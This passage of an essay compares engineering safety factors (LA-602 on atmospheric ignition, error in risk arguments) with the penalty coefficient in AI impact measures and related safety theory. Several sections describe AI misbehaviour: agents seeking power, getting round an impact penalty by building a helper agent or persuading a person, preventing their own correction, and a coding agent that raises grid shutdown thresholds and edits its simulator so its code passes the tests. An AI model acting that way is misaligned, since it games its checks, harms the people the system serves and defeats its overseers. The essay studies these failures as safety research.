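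Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument a year later in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. By then the question was mainly about the much larger bombs Teller wanted to build.

Hot air gains energy when its nitrogen nuclei fuse and loses it when its electrons swerve past nuclei and give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the rates of gain and loss over a range of temperatures and defined the safety factor as the loss divided by the gain. As long as this factor stays above 1, the fire goes out. In the engineer's terms, the loss is the capacity and the gain is the demand.

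Where they lacked knowledge, they chose to exaggerate the danger:

- They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of useful energy, which is the yield of the most energetic reaction that mattered. Other outcomes yield less.
- They had no measured fusion rate, so they took the physical size of a nitrogen nucleus and assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse. In one version of the calculation they assumed this even for slow nuclei, which in reality rarely get close enough because their electric charges repel each other.
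- They assumed that the energy stayed where the reaction released it, although fast particles would carry some of it away.

Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the ratio of losses to gains fell quickly as the air got hotter. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes the report's summary, which calls this "disquieting" and puts the ratio at "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature". Ten MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees.

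The factor of 1.6, about the same as an airliner's wing has, understates the margin against a fire that would kill everyone. It applies to exaggerated energy gains at a temperature that no bomb could produce over a large enough region. The fastest particles from the reaction would travel about 57 metres through air, so a much smaller ball of hot air would lose its energy before the fire took hold. Heating a ball of that radius to 10 MeV would take the energy from completely burning about 1.5 million kilograms of fissile material, and the report estimated that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available to heat it. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a ball of hot air that large, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which the ratio of 1.6 leaves out.

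Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called a chain reaction in air impossible in their summary but were less certain on the last page. They wrote that a "distant possibility" remained of "some other less simple mode of burning". They admitted that their argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations", and said more work was highly desirable. They also noted that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

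Bethe (1946) was more confident in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March. He put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Stars contain the same elements as air and water. If those elements reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have burned them up long ago or would shine much more brightly. He used this natural experiment only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for the insides of stars were themselves partly theoretical.

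Bethe relied mainly on the theory of how nuclei react at low energies, which had held in every laboratory test on light nuclei. He thought physicists should be very cautious about extending their knowledge to higher energies, "where new phenomena will certainly come in", but the particles around a bomb had less energy than those in ordinary laboratory experiments. He concluded that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins" and that any improved bomb would need a fresh calculation before its test.

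In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse, without telling the experimenters why. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so the assumption had been cautious, as intended. They also mention a reaction that the report had left out, in which neutrons from the explosions turned atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, bomb tests had doubled the share of radioactive carbon in the air. This changed the whole atmosphere, though it was nothing like an ignition, and three able physicists who were looking for dangerous reactions with nitrogen had not considered it.

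The 1.6 followed from the properties of nitrogen and electrons. A committee chose the 3.5 for pressure vessels, and a designer chooses λ, but the physicists could only calculate their margin and then decide whether to go ahead. Their safety therefore depended entirely on whether the calculation was right.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should believe after a competent report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argued that one in a billion is the wrong answer. The report gives the probability of the catastrophe *if its argument is sound*, and the argument might not be. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound and ¬A for its being flawed. Then

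P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X | A). In their example this is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, and so, almost exactly, is the total. The risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

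A lower estimate from the same argument therefore hardly helps. If further work on the report lowered its estimate to one in a trillion, the total would still be one in a million. Lowering the total would require making the argument more trustworthy.

One in a thousand is a modest allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate by Cokol, Iossifov and others (2007) that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Their most relevant example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State that some people worried might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, but its argument had about thirty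 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

The collider's safety analysis did contain a mistake. It argued that natural collisions of the same kind had never destroyed the Earth or the visible stars. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. When they corrected for this, the upper limit on the risk fell to one in a trillion per year. The mistake was harmless, as most mistakes probably are, but the collider had been running for five years before anyone knew that.

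In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. They had neglected a reaction of lithium-7, a component of the fuel, which turned out to supply most of the energy. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew. The designers made this mistake even though they were experts, the science was well established and everybody knew the stakes were high. The yield was 1.9 to 3.8 times the prediction, which is more than the factor of 1.6 in LA-602. These factors measure different things, but they show why Ord and colleagues think conservative assumptions are not enough, because overestimating the reactions included in a calculation doesn't protect against one that was left out.

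The weakest part of the argument is P(X | ¬A), the chance of disaster if the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. It could be very low, since a flaw in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in their example would be about two in a billion, and the report's figure would be nearly right. They reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to rely on the low figure. For the Large Hadron Collider, they supposed that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had given a good reason to believe it was.

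Critics also worried that such reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do that, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel. They accept some tiny probabilities, since people who run lotteries handle chances below one in a million every week. They distrust a probability that is far smaller than any reasonable estimate of the chance of error in the argument behind it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, reports an extreme case in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano suggested in a talk that the risk of a black-hole disaster at the Geneva collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a figure that small, even if the collider is perfectly safe.

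Independent arguments reduce the risk of error. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The case against atmospheric ignition is strong for this reason. Besides the margin of 1.6, the bombs were far too small to heat enough air, and evidence from stars suggested that the reactions were slow. These arguments share some nuclear theory, so they are not fully independent, but a single mistake would not have invalidated all of them.

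Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, notes that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". The formula changes estimates that large very little, since a chance of error that turns one in a billion into one in a million barely moves an estimate of 10%. The formula would matter a great deal if a developer claimed that an agent with a particular λ had less than one chance in a billion of causing a catastrophe. Most of the danger would then come from the possibility that d misses the harm, and raising λ does little to reduce that danger.

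### What an impact penalty lacks

Toxicologists could set a margin without human deaths to learn from because they had a scale for doses and an animal to test them on. A milligram per kilogram is the same quantity in a rat and a person, and a factor of 100 means the same reduction for every chemical. The penalty weight λ has no such scale, because its effect depends on the units of the reward and on how d measures impact. Raising λ also doesn't reliably increase safety the way lowering a poison's dose, even to zero, nearly always does, because a larger λ is safer only where the baseline is safe.

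Designers can test an impact penalty on simulated agents by lowering its weight, λ, until harm begins, much as toxicologists raise the dose in rats. But designers have no equivalent of the factor of ten that toxicologists use to extrapolate from rats to people. Toxicologists can check that factor against medicines and poisons whose effects they know in both species. Designers can't compare the λ that restrains a small agent with the λ that restrains one capable of a catastrophe, because nobody has observed the second.

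The Los Alamos physicists needed no substitute subject because they had an experimentally tested theory that gave them the gain and the loss in the same units. No comparable theory predicts, from a value of λ, the probability that an agent will do serious harm. Bethe expected new phenomena at higher energies, but he only had to extrapolate downwards, from the energies that laboratories had explored to the lower ones around a bomb. The designer of a more capable agent has to extrapolate upwards from weaker agents.

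## What theory says about the coefficient

A designer can avoid extrapolating from weaker agents by tuning λ on the agent itself. She starts with a λ so large that the agent does nothing, lowers it a little at a time, and stops as soon as the agent does something useful. This works only if useful behaviour appears before dangerous behaviour as λ falls and her steps are small enough for her to stop between the two.

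### Lowering λ until the agent is useful

Armstrong and Levinstein described this method in 2015 and doubted that it was safe. They pointed out that a designer who doesn't know roughly where the right λ lies doesn't know how quickly to approach it. The agent might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip the safe values and land on a dangerous one. They also thought there might be no safe values. Even news that a powerful AI had done something could affect economic policy or later AI research. If every useful action has effects like these, the agent must either do nothing or have a large impact.

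An invented example shows how both problems can arise. An agent can do nothing (reward 0, impact 0), follow a modest plan (reward 1, impact 1), or follow a drastic, harmful plan (reward 10, impact 20). It chooses the option with the highest value of reward − λ × impact.

The modest plan beats doing nothing when λ is below 1. It beats the drastic plan when 1 − λ is greater than 10 − 20λ, so λ must be above 9/19, or about 0.47. The usable range is therefore about 0.47 to 1. Suppose the designer starts at 4 and divides λ by three each time. At 4 and 1.33 the agent does nothing, and at 0.44 it carries out the drastic plan. Halving λ each time would have worked, because the top of the range is about 2.1 times the bottom, and dividing by less than that can't skip the range. But the designer would have to know that ratio in advance. Lindner and colleagues make the same criticism of lowering λ in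 fixed steps, and say it applies to the other common ways of tuning such numbers.

Suppose the drastic plan has an impact of only 8. It beats doing nothing once λ falls below 1.25, when the modest plan still has a negative value. At λ = 1, where the modest plan breaks even, the drastic plan is worth 2. No value of λ makes the agent choose the modest plan.

The difference is how much reward each plan earns per unit of impact. The modest plan earns 1. The drastic plan earns 0.5 if its impact is 20, and 1.25 if its impact is 8. As λ falls, the agent first adopts the plan that earns the most reward per unit of impact, so the method is safe only if that plan is harmless.

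The designer can improve her chances by capping the reward. Armstrong and Levinstein recommended a cap that an agent could nearly reach without much difficulty. Suppose the modest plan now earns 0.9 and the drastic plan earns the maximum of 1.

| Modest plan | Drastic plan | Usable range of λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reward 1, impact 1 | reward 10, impact 20 | 0.47 to 1 |
| reward 1, impact 1 | reward 10, impact 8 | none |
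| reward 0.9, impact 1 | reward 1, impact 8 | 0.014 to 0.9 |

With the cap, the top of the range is 63 times the bottom, so even a designer who divides λ by three each time will land inside it. She can widen the range this way without failure data because she wrote the reward and knows its maximum. But the cap has to reduce the drastic plan's advantage. If she only divided every reward by ten, the plans would earn 0.1 and 1, and the drastic plan would still earn more per unit of impact. A cap also has a drawback, which is that the agent gains little from finding a harmless plan that is much better than the modest one.

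Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested exempting the effect that the designer wants, because she can describe it much more precisely than the harms she fears. If the AI's job is to send a message, the penalty can compare only worlds in which the same message went out, so the content of the message adds nothing to the penalty. In the second version of the example, exempting the modest plan's effect reduces that plan's impact to 0. The agent then prefers the modest plan to the drastic one at any λ above 1.125, with no upper limit, so the designer could simply choose a huge λ. But the exemption also covers a harmful message, and a powerful AI could do a great deal of damage with one.

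A usable range of λ may exist for a weak agent but not for a stronger one. In a chaotic environment, small actions eventually lead to large differences. A slight movement, for example, can change the weather weeks later. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent with better predictions foresees more of these differences, so it incurs large penalties for ordinary actions such as moving about. It may then do nothing unless λ is so small that the penalty can't prevent real harm. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the designer may not notice when she has left the safe range, because the agent may know about long-term effects that she can't foresee. She would stop lowering λ once the agent became useful, unaware that it had also become dangerous.

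### Whether useful plans come first

Turner was more optimistic about the order in which plans become worthwhile as λ falls. He introduced AUP in the post *Towards a New Impact Measure* and developed the argument in a later series, *Reframing Impact*. He argued that agents with the wrong goals tend to cause catastrophes because they seek power, such as resources or protection from being switched off. An agent that takes over the world's factories to make paperclips greatly changes its ability to pursue almost any other goal, so AUP gives the takeover a large penalty. Making a few paperclips in one factory changes that ability very little. As the designer lowers λ, the modest plan should therefore become worthwhile long before the takeover does. For this reason, Turner's thesis recommended lowering λ until the agent behaves effectively.

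The argument also needs a limit on reward, because a takeover that earned enough could still come first. TurnTrout told a commenter that his measure of success always lay between 0 and 1. If the modest plan earns 0.9 out of a possible 1, the drastic plan can come first only if its impact is less than about 1.1 times as large. A takeover that changed the agent's power hundreds of times more than the modest plan would come far later. TurnTrout also claimed that a designer could set the permitted level of impact from four numbers. The three-plan example shows how four could be enough, since the rewards and impacts of the modest and drastic plans determine the whole range.

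The claim about power remains a conjecture. Turner proved that in many simplified environments, most reward functions give an ideal agent a reason to seek power. This makes it likely that an ambitious agent with the wrong goal will seek power, but a catastrophe might not require power-seeking. The badly designed chemical plant could release its toxin even if no agent gained control of anything, and an agent that already runs a country's electricity grid might not need more power to do enormous harm.

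AUP can also miss a gain in power because it measures only the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel describe Armstrong's argument that an agent could build a second agent without the penalty and let that one gain the power. They add that the first agent could instead persuade a person to act for it. The first agent's abilities might hardly change. In the three-plan example, the drastic plan's measured impact might then fall from 20 to 8, and the usable range would disappear.

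They note that this trick doesn't help an agent avoid the penalty for *losing* abilities, which AUP also imposes. But a very powerful agent has so many options that it could do great damage and still pursue most of the goals it could before.

A reader of the original post raised the opposite worry, that an AUP agent might be unable to do anything useful. Some useful work does require gaining power. A company developing a cure for a common disease acquires money, staff and influence, and an AI system doing the same work might need them too. If the useful plan and the harmful plan need similar amounts of power, the penalty doesn't ensure that the useful one will come first.

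By 2022 Turner was less confident. His thesis acknowledged that he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues wrote that a formula for a desirable motive doesn't tell anyone how to train that motive into an AI. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, but the trained system may not pursue the reward as its goal. If it doesn't, a larger λ in the reward may not produce a more cautious agent. The same doubt applies to the rest of the theory, which assumes that the agent maximises its reward minus the penalty.

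Turner's argument is still a good reason to expect a usable range of coefficients for some tasks, provided the reward is capped and the impact measure counts power wherever it ends up. The designer can't work out from the argument where that range is.

### Rescaling λ with the reward

The designer has to rescale λ whenever she rescales the reward, for a simple reason. If she multiplies every reward by a number c but leaves λ alone, the agent maximises

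c × reward − λ × impact = c × (reward − (λ/c) × impact)

The factor c outside the brackets doesn't affect which plan scores highest, so the agent behaves as if the designer had divided λ by c. In the first version of the example, the agent chooses the modest plan when λ = 0.7. If the designer multiplies the rewards by ten, the plans earn 10 and 100, the usable range becomes about 4.7 to 10, and with λ still at 0.7, the agent chooses the drastic plan.

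The scale of the reward can also change without anyone rewriting the reward function. In one set of experiments, Turner and colleagues let the agent continue after reaching its goal, so it could collect the reward many times without a matching increase in the penalty. They multiplied the reward by 0.004 to compensate. The scale of the penalty matters too. Overman and Bayati add up the concerns of several overseers, which may be weaker AI models. Ten similar overseers therefore produce about ten times the penalty of one, and λ should be about a tenth as large.

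In some simple settings, theory gives the exact upper limit of the usable range. In the test worlds of Turner's thesis, the agent earns 1 for reaching its goal, which ends the episode. It can't pursue any auxiliary goal afterwards, so AUP counts finishing as losing everything the agent could have attained by doing nothing. The scaled penalty is therefore λ, and finishing is worth 1 − λ. An agent with a λ above 1 never finishes, whatever the auxiliary goals are. The lower limit can't be calculated this way because it depends on the size of the penalty for each harmful action.

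### λ as the price of a limit

A designer can give the agent a fixed budget of impact and let it choose the most rewarding plan within that budget. Multiplying the rewards by ten then doesn't change the agent's choice, so the units of reward don't matter. When a λ has the same effect as such a budget, Lindner and colleagues interpret it as a Lagrange multiplier, which is the amount of reward deducted per unit of impact.

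An impact budget can select the modest plan even when no per-unit penalty can. In the first version of the example, any budget from 1 to just under 20 selects the modest plan, a much wider range than the 0.47 to 1 that works for λ. In the second version, any budget from 1 to just under 8 selects it, but no λ does, because the drastic plan yields more reward per unit of impact. An agent penalized per unit therefore prefers the drastic plan to the modest one unless λ is so high that doing nothing is better than both.

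This advantage disappears if the budget limits only the *average* impact and the agent can choose at random. With a budget of 1, it could carry out the drastic plan with probability 1/8 and otherwise do nothing. Its average impact would be 1 and its average reward 1.25, compared with a reward of 1 for the modest plan. The limit therefore has to apply to every outcome.

Another drawback of a limit on impact is that an agent has no reason to avoid damage that stays within it. With a limit of 1, the agent would smash a vase to finish one second sooner if the damage counted as 0.5. TurnTrout told a commenter who preferred a limit that there were good theoretical reasons not to use one, besides the extra computation.

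The designer still has to choose the size of the budget. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that methods of this kind only replace the difficulty of writing a reward with the difficulty of writing constraints. Here the designer would need to know the smallest impact of any seriously harmful plan, and she would want to set the budget well below it. TurnTrout expressed that gap by saying that the first catastrophe has 1 + α times the impact of the first reasonable plan. If α were 1, the designer could set any budget less than twice the one she needed without permitting a catastrophe. But she would have to measure the impact of a catastrophe to know α.

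### λ from the expected time until correction

In the simplified setting of Turner and colleagues, which they treat as a game between a human and an agent, λ is p/(1 − p), where p is the chance at each step that the human reveals the true reward. A designer who knows only the average time until correction, t steps, can take p to be 1/t, which assumes as little as possible about the timing. The formula then becomes

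λ = 1/(t − 1)

An agent that expects correction after 101 steps on average gets a λ of 0.01. The designer could estimate t from records of how often people have corrected similar agents. She also doesn't need to rescale this λ if she multiplies all possible rewards by the same number, because lost abilities and reward are in the same units in the game.

According to the formula, λ should be smaller the longer an agent will work without correction, and an agent that nobody will ever correct should have no penalty at all. An engineer would expect the opposite. The penalty shrinks because the average reward, which the agent in the game maximises, already includes the designer's doubts. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that breaking the vase is worth −5 points, the average reward falls by 0.5 when the agent breaks it. λ adds only the value of keeping options open until better instructions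 arrive.

The designer therefore has to assign a probability to each possible true reward, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard. If she never thought of a harm, none of her possible rewards includes it, so neither the average nor the penalty protects against it. People usually read λ loosely, as a measure of how wrong the reward might be, and that reading was supposed to cover harms she hadn't thought of.

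The game also assumes that the correction arrives whatever the agent does. Its formula penalizes a loss of ability but rewards a gain, since a more able agent will be better at pursuing the true reward once it learns what that is. The paper warns that, in practice, an agent could use its extra ability to prevent the correction. AUP discourages this by penalizing gains too, but then the game no longer gives the right λ.

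### λ from the quality of the reward

A designer might instead measure how good her reward is and set λ accordingly. Laidlaw and colleagues developed a theory of this kind. Their baseline is a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving, rather than doing nothing. They call the designer's reward a proxy because it stands in for the true reward.

In their traffic example, the designer wants to reduce the total time people spend commuting and uses average speed as the proxy. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the two rewards are correlated. But an agent that maximises average speed may find unusual behaviour that raises the average while making commutes longer. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when optimising a correlated proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

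They prove that a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy can prevent this, and that the penalty needed is smaller when the correlation, r, is stronger. They measure the departure by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For each combination of a situation and an action, let w be its frequency under the agent divided by its frequency under the base policy. The χ² divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under the base policy. It is zero if the agent behaves exactly like the base policy, and infinite if the agent does something that the base policy never does.

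A short calculation shows how r can determine λ. Measure each reward from its average under the base policy, in units of its standard deviation. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an error, and the error has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By changing its behaviour, the agent can gain at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² from the error alone. If the proxy rises by more than this, the true reward must have risen too. Now let the agent maximise

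gain in proxy reward − λ × √χ²

If λ is at least √(1 − r²), the agent will do at least as well as the base policy on the true reward. If λ is 1 or more, it gains nothing by departing from the base policy. The useful values of λ therefore lie between √(1 − r²) and 1, which means from 0.44 to 1 when r is 0.9, and from 0.87 to 1 when r is 0.5. (To return to the proxy's original units, the designer multiplies λ by the proxy's standard deviation, so λ changes with the scale of the reward as it should.)

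To estimate r, the designer would have people judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour by what they really want, and compare their judgements with the proxy. If the sample contains no catastrophes, her estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose r is 0.9 for everyday behaviour, but one in a billion of the base policy's actions causes a catastrophe a million times as large as the everyday standard deviation of the true reward, and the proxy doesn't measure catastrophes. They raise the variance of the true reward from 1 to about 1,001, which lowers the correlation from 0.9 to about 0.03. The lowest safe λ then rises from 0.44 to 0.9996, which allows almost no improvement on the base policy. A designer who had people judge a million actions would have about a 99.9% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and would then set λ to 0.44.

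The guarantee is also only about averages and only relative to the base policy. If the base policy is dangerous, an agent that does slightly better may be dangerous too.

### A condition that rules out harmful actions

Overman and Bayati prove a stronger guarantee with simpler mathematics. Their agent chooses from a list of possible actions that includes a safe baseline, such as handing the decision to a person. Let B be the largest amount of reward that any action offers beyond the baseline, and let κ be the smallest penalty on any harmful action. The agent never chooses a harmful action if

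λ ≥ B/κ

A harmful action gains the agent at most B and incurs a penalty of at least λ × κ. Once λ × κ is as large as B, no harmful action can score higher than the baseline, and the agent breaks ties in favour of the baseline.

In the first version of the three-plan example, B is 10 and κ is 20, so a λ of 0.5 is enough, which is slightly above the true lower limit of 0.47. In the second version, κ is 8 and the condition requires a λ of 1.25, at which the agent is safe but does nothing. With the capped reward, B is 1 and the required λ falls to 0.125, so the agent can still carry out the modest plan. The condition guarantees safety but not usefulness, which the designer has to check separately.

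The designer can often find B without any failures. If the reward can't exceed 1 and the baseline earns 0, B is at most 1, and overestimating it only makes the agent more cautious. κ is much harder to find because it is the smallest penalty on any harmful action, including those nobody has imagined. If she tests a thousand harmful actions, the next one might still have a smaller penalty than all of them. Even if she measures every penalty exactly, her estimate of κ can be too high but never too low, and an estimate that is too high makes her choose too small a λ. If a tempting harmful action has no penalty, no λ will prevent it.

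Errors by the overseers also raise the λ the designer needs. Overman and Bayati assume a limit on how wrong each overseer's scores can be. They add these limits together and subtract twice the total from κ, because an overseer may misjudge both the harmful action and the baseline. If κ would be 20 with perfect overseers and the total error is at most 4, the condition becomes λ ≥ 10/12, or about 0.83. If the total error could be 5, λ has to be at least 1, and the agent no longer carries out the modest plan. If the total error could be 10 or more, the condition gives no guarantee for any λ.

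A designer who cares mainly about catastrophes may be able to use a smaller λ. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1, and the penalty on any action is at least c times the harm it causes. Overman and Bayati show that a λ of at least B/(c × ε) then rules out every action whose harm is ε or more. If B is 10 and c is 20, preventing only the worst possible harm requires a λ of 0.5, while preventing every harm of 0.01 or more requires a λ of 50. The designer could let an agent break a few vases and still rule out a catastrophe. She could estimate c by comparing the penalty for one broken vase with the penalty for a hundred, but she would have to assume that the same ratio holds for harms far larger than any she had measured.

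## Whether an AI system has a capacity and a demand

The condition λ ≥ B/κ can be written as λκ ≥ B. It requires the smallest penalty on any harmful action to be at least as large as the most reward that any action offers beyond the safe baseline. This resembles an engineer's design rule, and an engineer might call λκ the capacity and B the demand, then ask for a margin between them. Hanging weights on a rope shows what capacity and demand mean for the rope, but the terms might be only a metaphor when applied to an AI system.

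### What engineers take for granted

A safety factor of five tells an engineer something useful about a rope because of several facts that she rarely has to mention:

- Capacity and demand have the same unit. Both are in kilograms, so one can be divided by the other.
- Failure is a definite event. The rope either breaks or holds.
- More load brings more danger. A rope that holds 1,000 kilograms will also hold 500.
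- The load doesn't look for the weak point. A crate doesn't search the rope for a worn strand and pull there.
- Conditions hold still between the test and the job. A rope that was strong when new may be weak after a year in salt water.

These rules don't always hold for real structures. The wind that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was much weaker than the wind its designers had allowed for.

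Engineers also know a lot about the job before they choose a margin. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist who used to work at an engineering firm, describes how colleagues there built parts that had to work the first time, including sensors for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew what each sensor had to measure, how much error was acceptable, and what heat and radiation it would meet. The essay contrasts this with an AI system, as capable as a top human, whose job is to found and run a company. Nobody can write down what that system should be doing on a given day three years from now, so the load can't be specified.

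### A safety factor for prediction errors

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied safety factors to programs that learn to make predictions from data, such as medical diagnoses. His term was "safety reserves". The designer is unsure about some feature of the conditions of use, written θ, such as how far the patients will differ from those in the training data. For each possible θ, she compares the model's average loss with the loss of the best model she could have built if she had known θ. The reserve is the worst of these comparisons:

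reserve = largest value, over all θ, of (model's loss) / (best possible loss)

Suppose a model misdiagnoses 3% of city patients, when the best possible model would misdiagnose 2%, and 10% of rural patients, when the best would misdiagnose 5%. The ratios are 1.5 and 2, so the reserve is 2. (Varshney also allowed a version that uses differences, like an engineer's safety margin. Here the worst difference is five percentage points.)

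Both losses have the same unit, but their ratio doesn't show what level of loss counts as failure. It compares the model with the best possible model, so lower is better and 1 is perfect. If even the best model would misdiagnose 30% of rural patients, a model that did the same would get a perfect score and still be dangerous. The designer also has to list the possible values of θ, and the list can't include values the designer didn't anticipate.

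In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) discussed another ratio, this one with a stated limit. The risk of harm to a protected group, such as a racial minority, must be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. The limit comes from a rule of thumb for detecting discrimination, so it rests on convention, as many engineering factors do. They also conceded that machines such as surgical robots and self-driving cars have far too many possible outcomes to list, let alone assign a value to.

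### What would count as failure

A designer who wants to know how far a system is from failure has to define failure. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) wanted a definition that would distinguish a catastrophe from a minor accident such as a broken vase. They considered measuring an agent against the best that any agent could do, but an agent can fall well short of that and still be useful. They also considered measuring it against the worst that any agent could do, which is what a malicious agent would achieve. But the usual worry about AI is that it will cause harm as a side effect, which can be severe without approaching that worst case. People who cut down a rainforest do terrible harm to its animals, but much less than if they had set out to torture them.

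They chose two reference values instead. The baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it counts as harm. The orthogonal value is what she can expect from a world unrelated to her preferences. Formally, it is the value of a sequence of states that is independent of those preferences and follows the simplest probability distribution that can be written as a program. In Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks, that might be a world of random blocks or one of empty air. Such a world lacks the designer's city, but it also lacks the city she would hate most. The gap between the two values is therefore roughly the value of what people have built and would go on building.

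Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

value ≤ baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value)

In their small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers the value to 7.7 does damage of degree about 0.01, and one that lowers it to 3.9 does damage of degree about 0.5.

In earlier work, they used a different lower reference, the result of a very capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. They dropped it because it depended on what such an agent would do, which a definition of catastrophe shouldn't assume.

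The definition lets a designer measure degrees of failure, but it uses an average value, so a 1% chance of losing everything counts as a failure of degree 0.01, the same as a certain loss of 1%. A designer worried about rare disasters would have to apply the scale to individual outcomes instead. She would also have to estimate both reference values for the real world, which is much harder than for a grid.

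### The objective as the structure and optimisation as the load

One way to find a capacity in an AI system is to treat the designer's reward as the structure. It holds up while the agent pursues it weakly and gives way when the agent pursues it hard. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, an earlier paper, studied an agent that starts from a default way of choosing plans and shifts towards plans with higher rewards. A number they call optimisation pressure sets how far it shifts. (They write this number as λ, but it works in the opposite direction to the penalty coefficient. Doubling the pressure is like halving the penalty for departing from the default.)

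In an invented example, an agent picks at random from a billion plans by default. A million are good, with a reward and a true value of 1. One is a disaster with a true value of −100, but the designer mistakenly gave it a reward of 2. The rest have a reward and a true value of 0. In the paper's model, a pressure of p multiplies each plan's probability by e^(p × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

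| Pressure | Chance of a good plan | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | one in a billion | 0.001 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.002% | 0.13 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.06% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 94% | 2% | −1.1 |
| 15 | 23% | 77% | −76 |

Some pressure helps, but too much is ruinous. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They prove that, under a mild condition, a reward can contain arbitrarily little information about the designer's preferences and still lead the agent to do better than the default at some pressure, but the proof doesn't identify that pressure.

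In the example, the average true value falls to zero at a pressure of about 9.2. If that is the capacity, an agent running at a pressure of 7 has a safety factor of about 1.3. Capacity and demand have the same unit, and failure is well defined. But if the reward gives the disaster 3 instead of 2, the capacity drops to 4.6, and at a pressure of 7 the agent picks the disaster 39% of the time. Changing the reward for one plan in a billion has halved the capacity. Strong optimisation in effect searches for that plan, but tests at low pressure would almost never come across it.

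Marklund and colleagues give a more realistic case. An electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen when sensors detect danger and shut down part of the grid, so the agent raises the thresholds that trigger a shutdown. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to do either. If the agent is treated as a load on the system, it is a load that finds the system's weak point and also alters the test of its strength.

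They also calculate the minimum number of bits a reward would need to be safe under unlimited pressure. This minimum is a factor that grows as safe outcomes get rarer, divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices prove impossible. Suppose, however, that the safety threshold is 0.5, an agent with an unrelated goal would score about 0.01, and each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable. The formula then requires about 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. The result is alarming only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, which may be true of the real world but doesn't follow from the theorem.

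Experimenters can measure this kind of capacity for a learned reward, but the result depends on the optimiser they use, because a different one may find a different weak point.

### Safeguards as the structure and capability as the load

A developer can also treat the safeguards around a system, such as monitors, filters and limited permissions, as the structure, and the system's capability as the load. But the two have no common unit. Developers measure capability by test scores or by the length of the tasks a system can finish, and they might measure a filter by the share of attacks it blocks, so a ratio such as 95% divided by 16 hours is meaningless.

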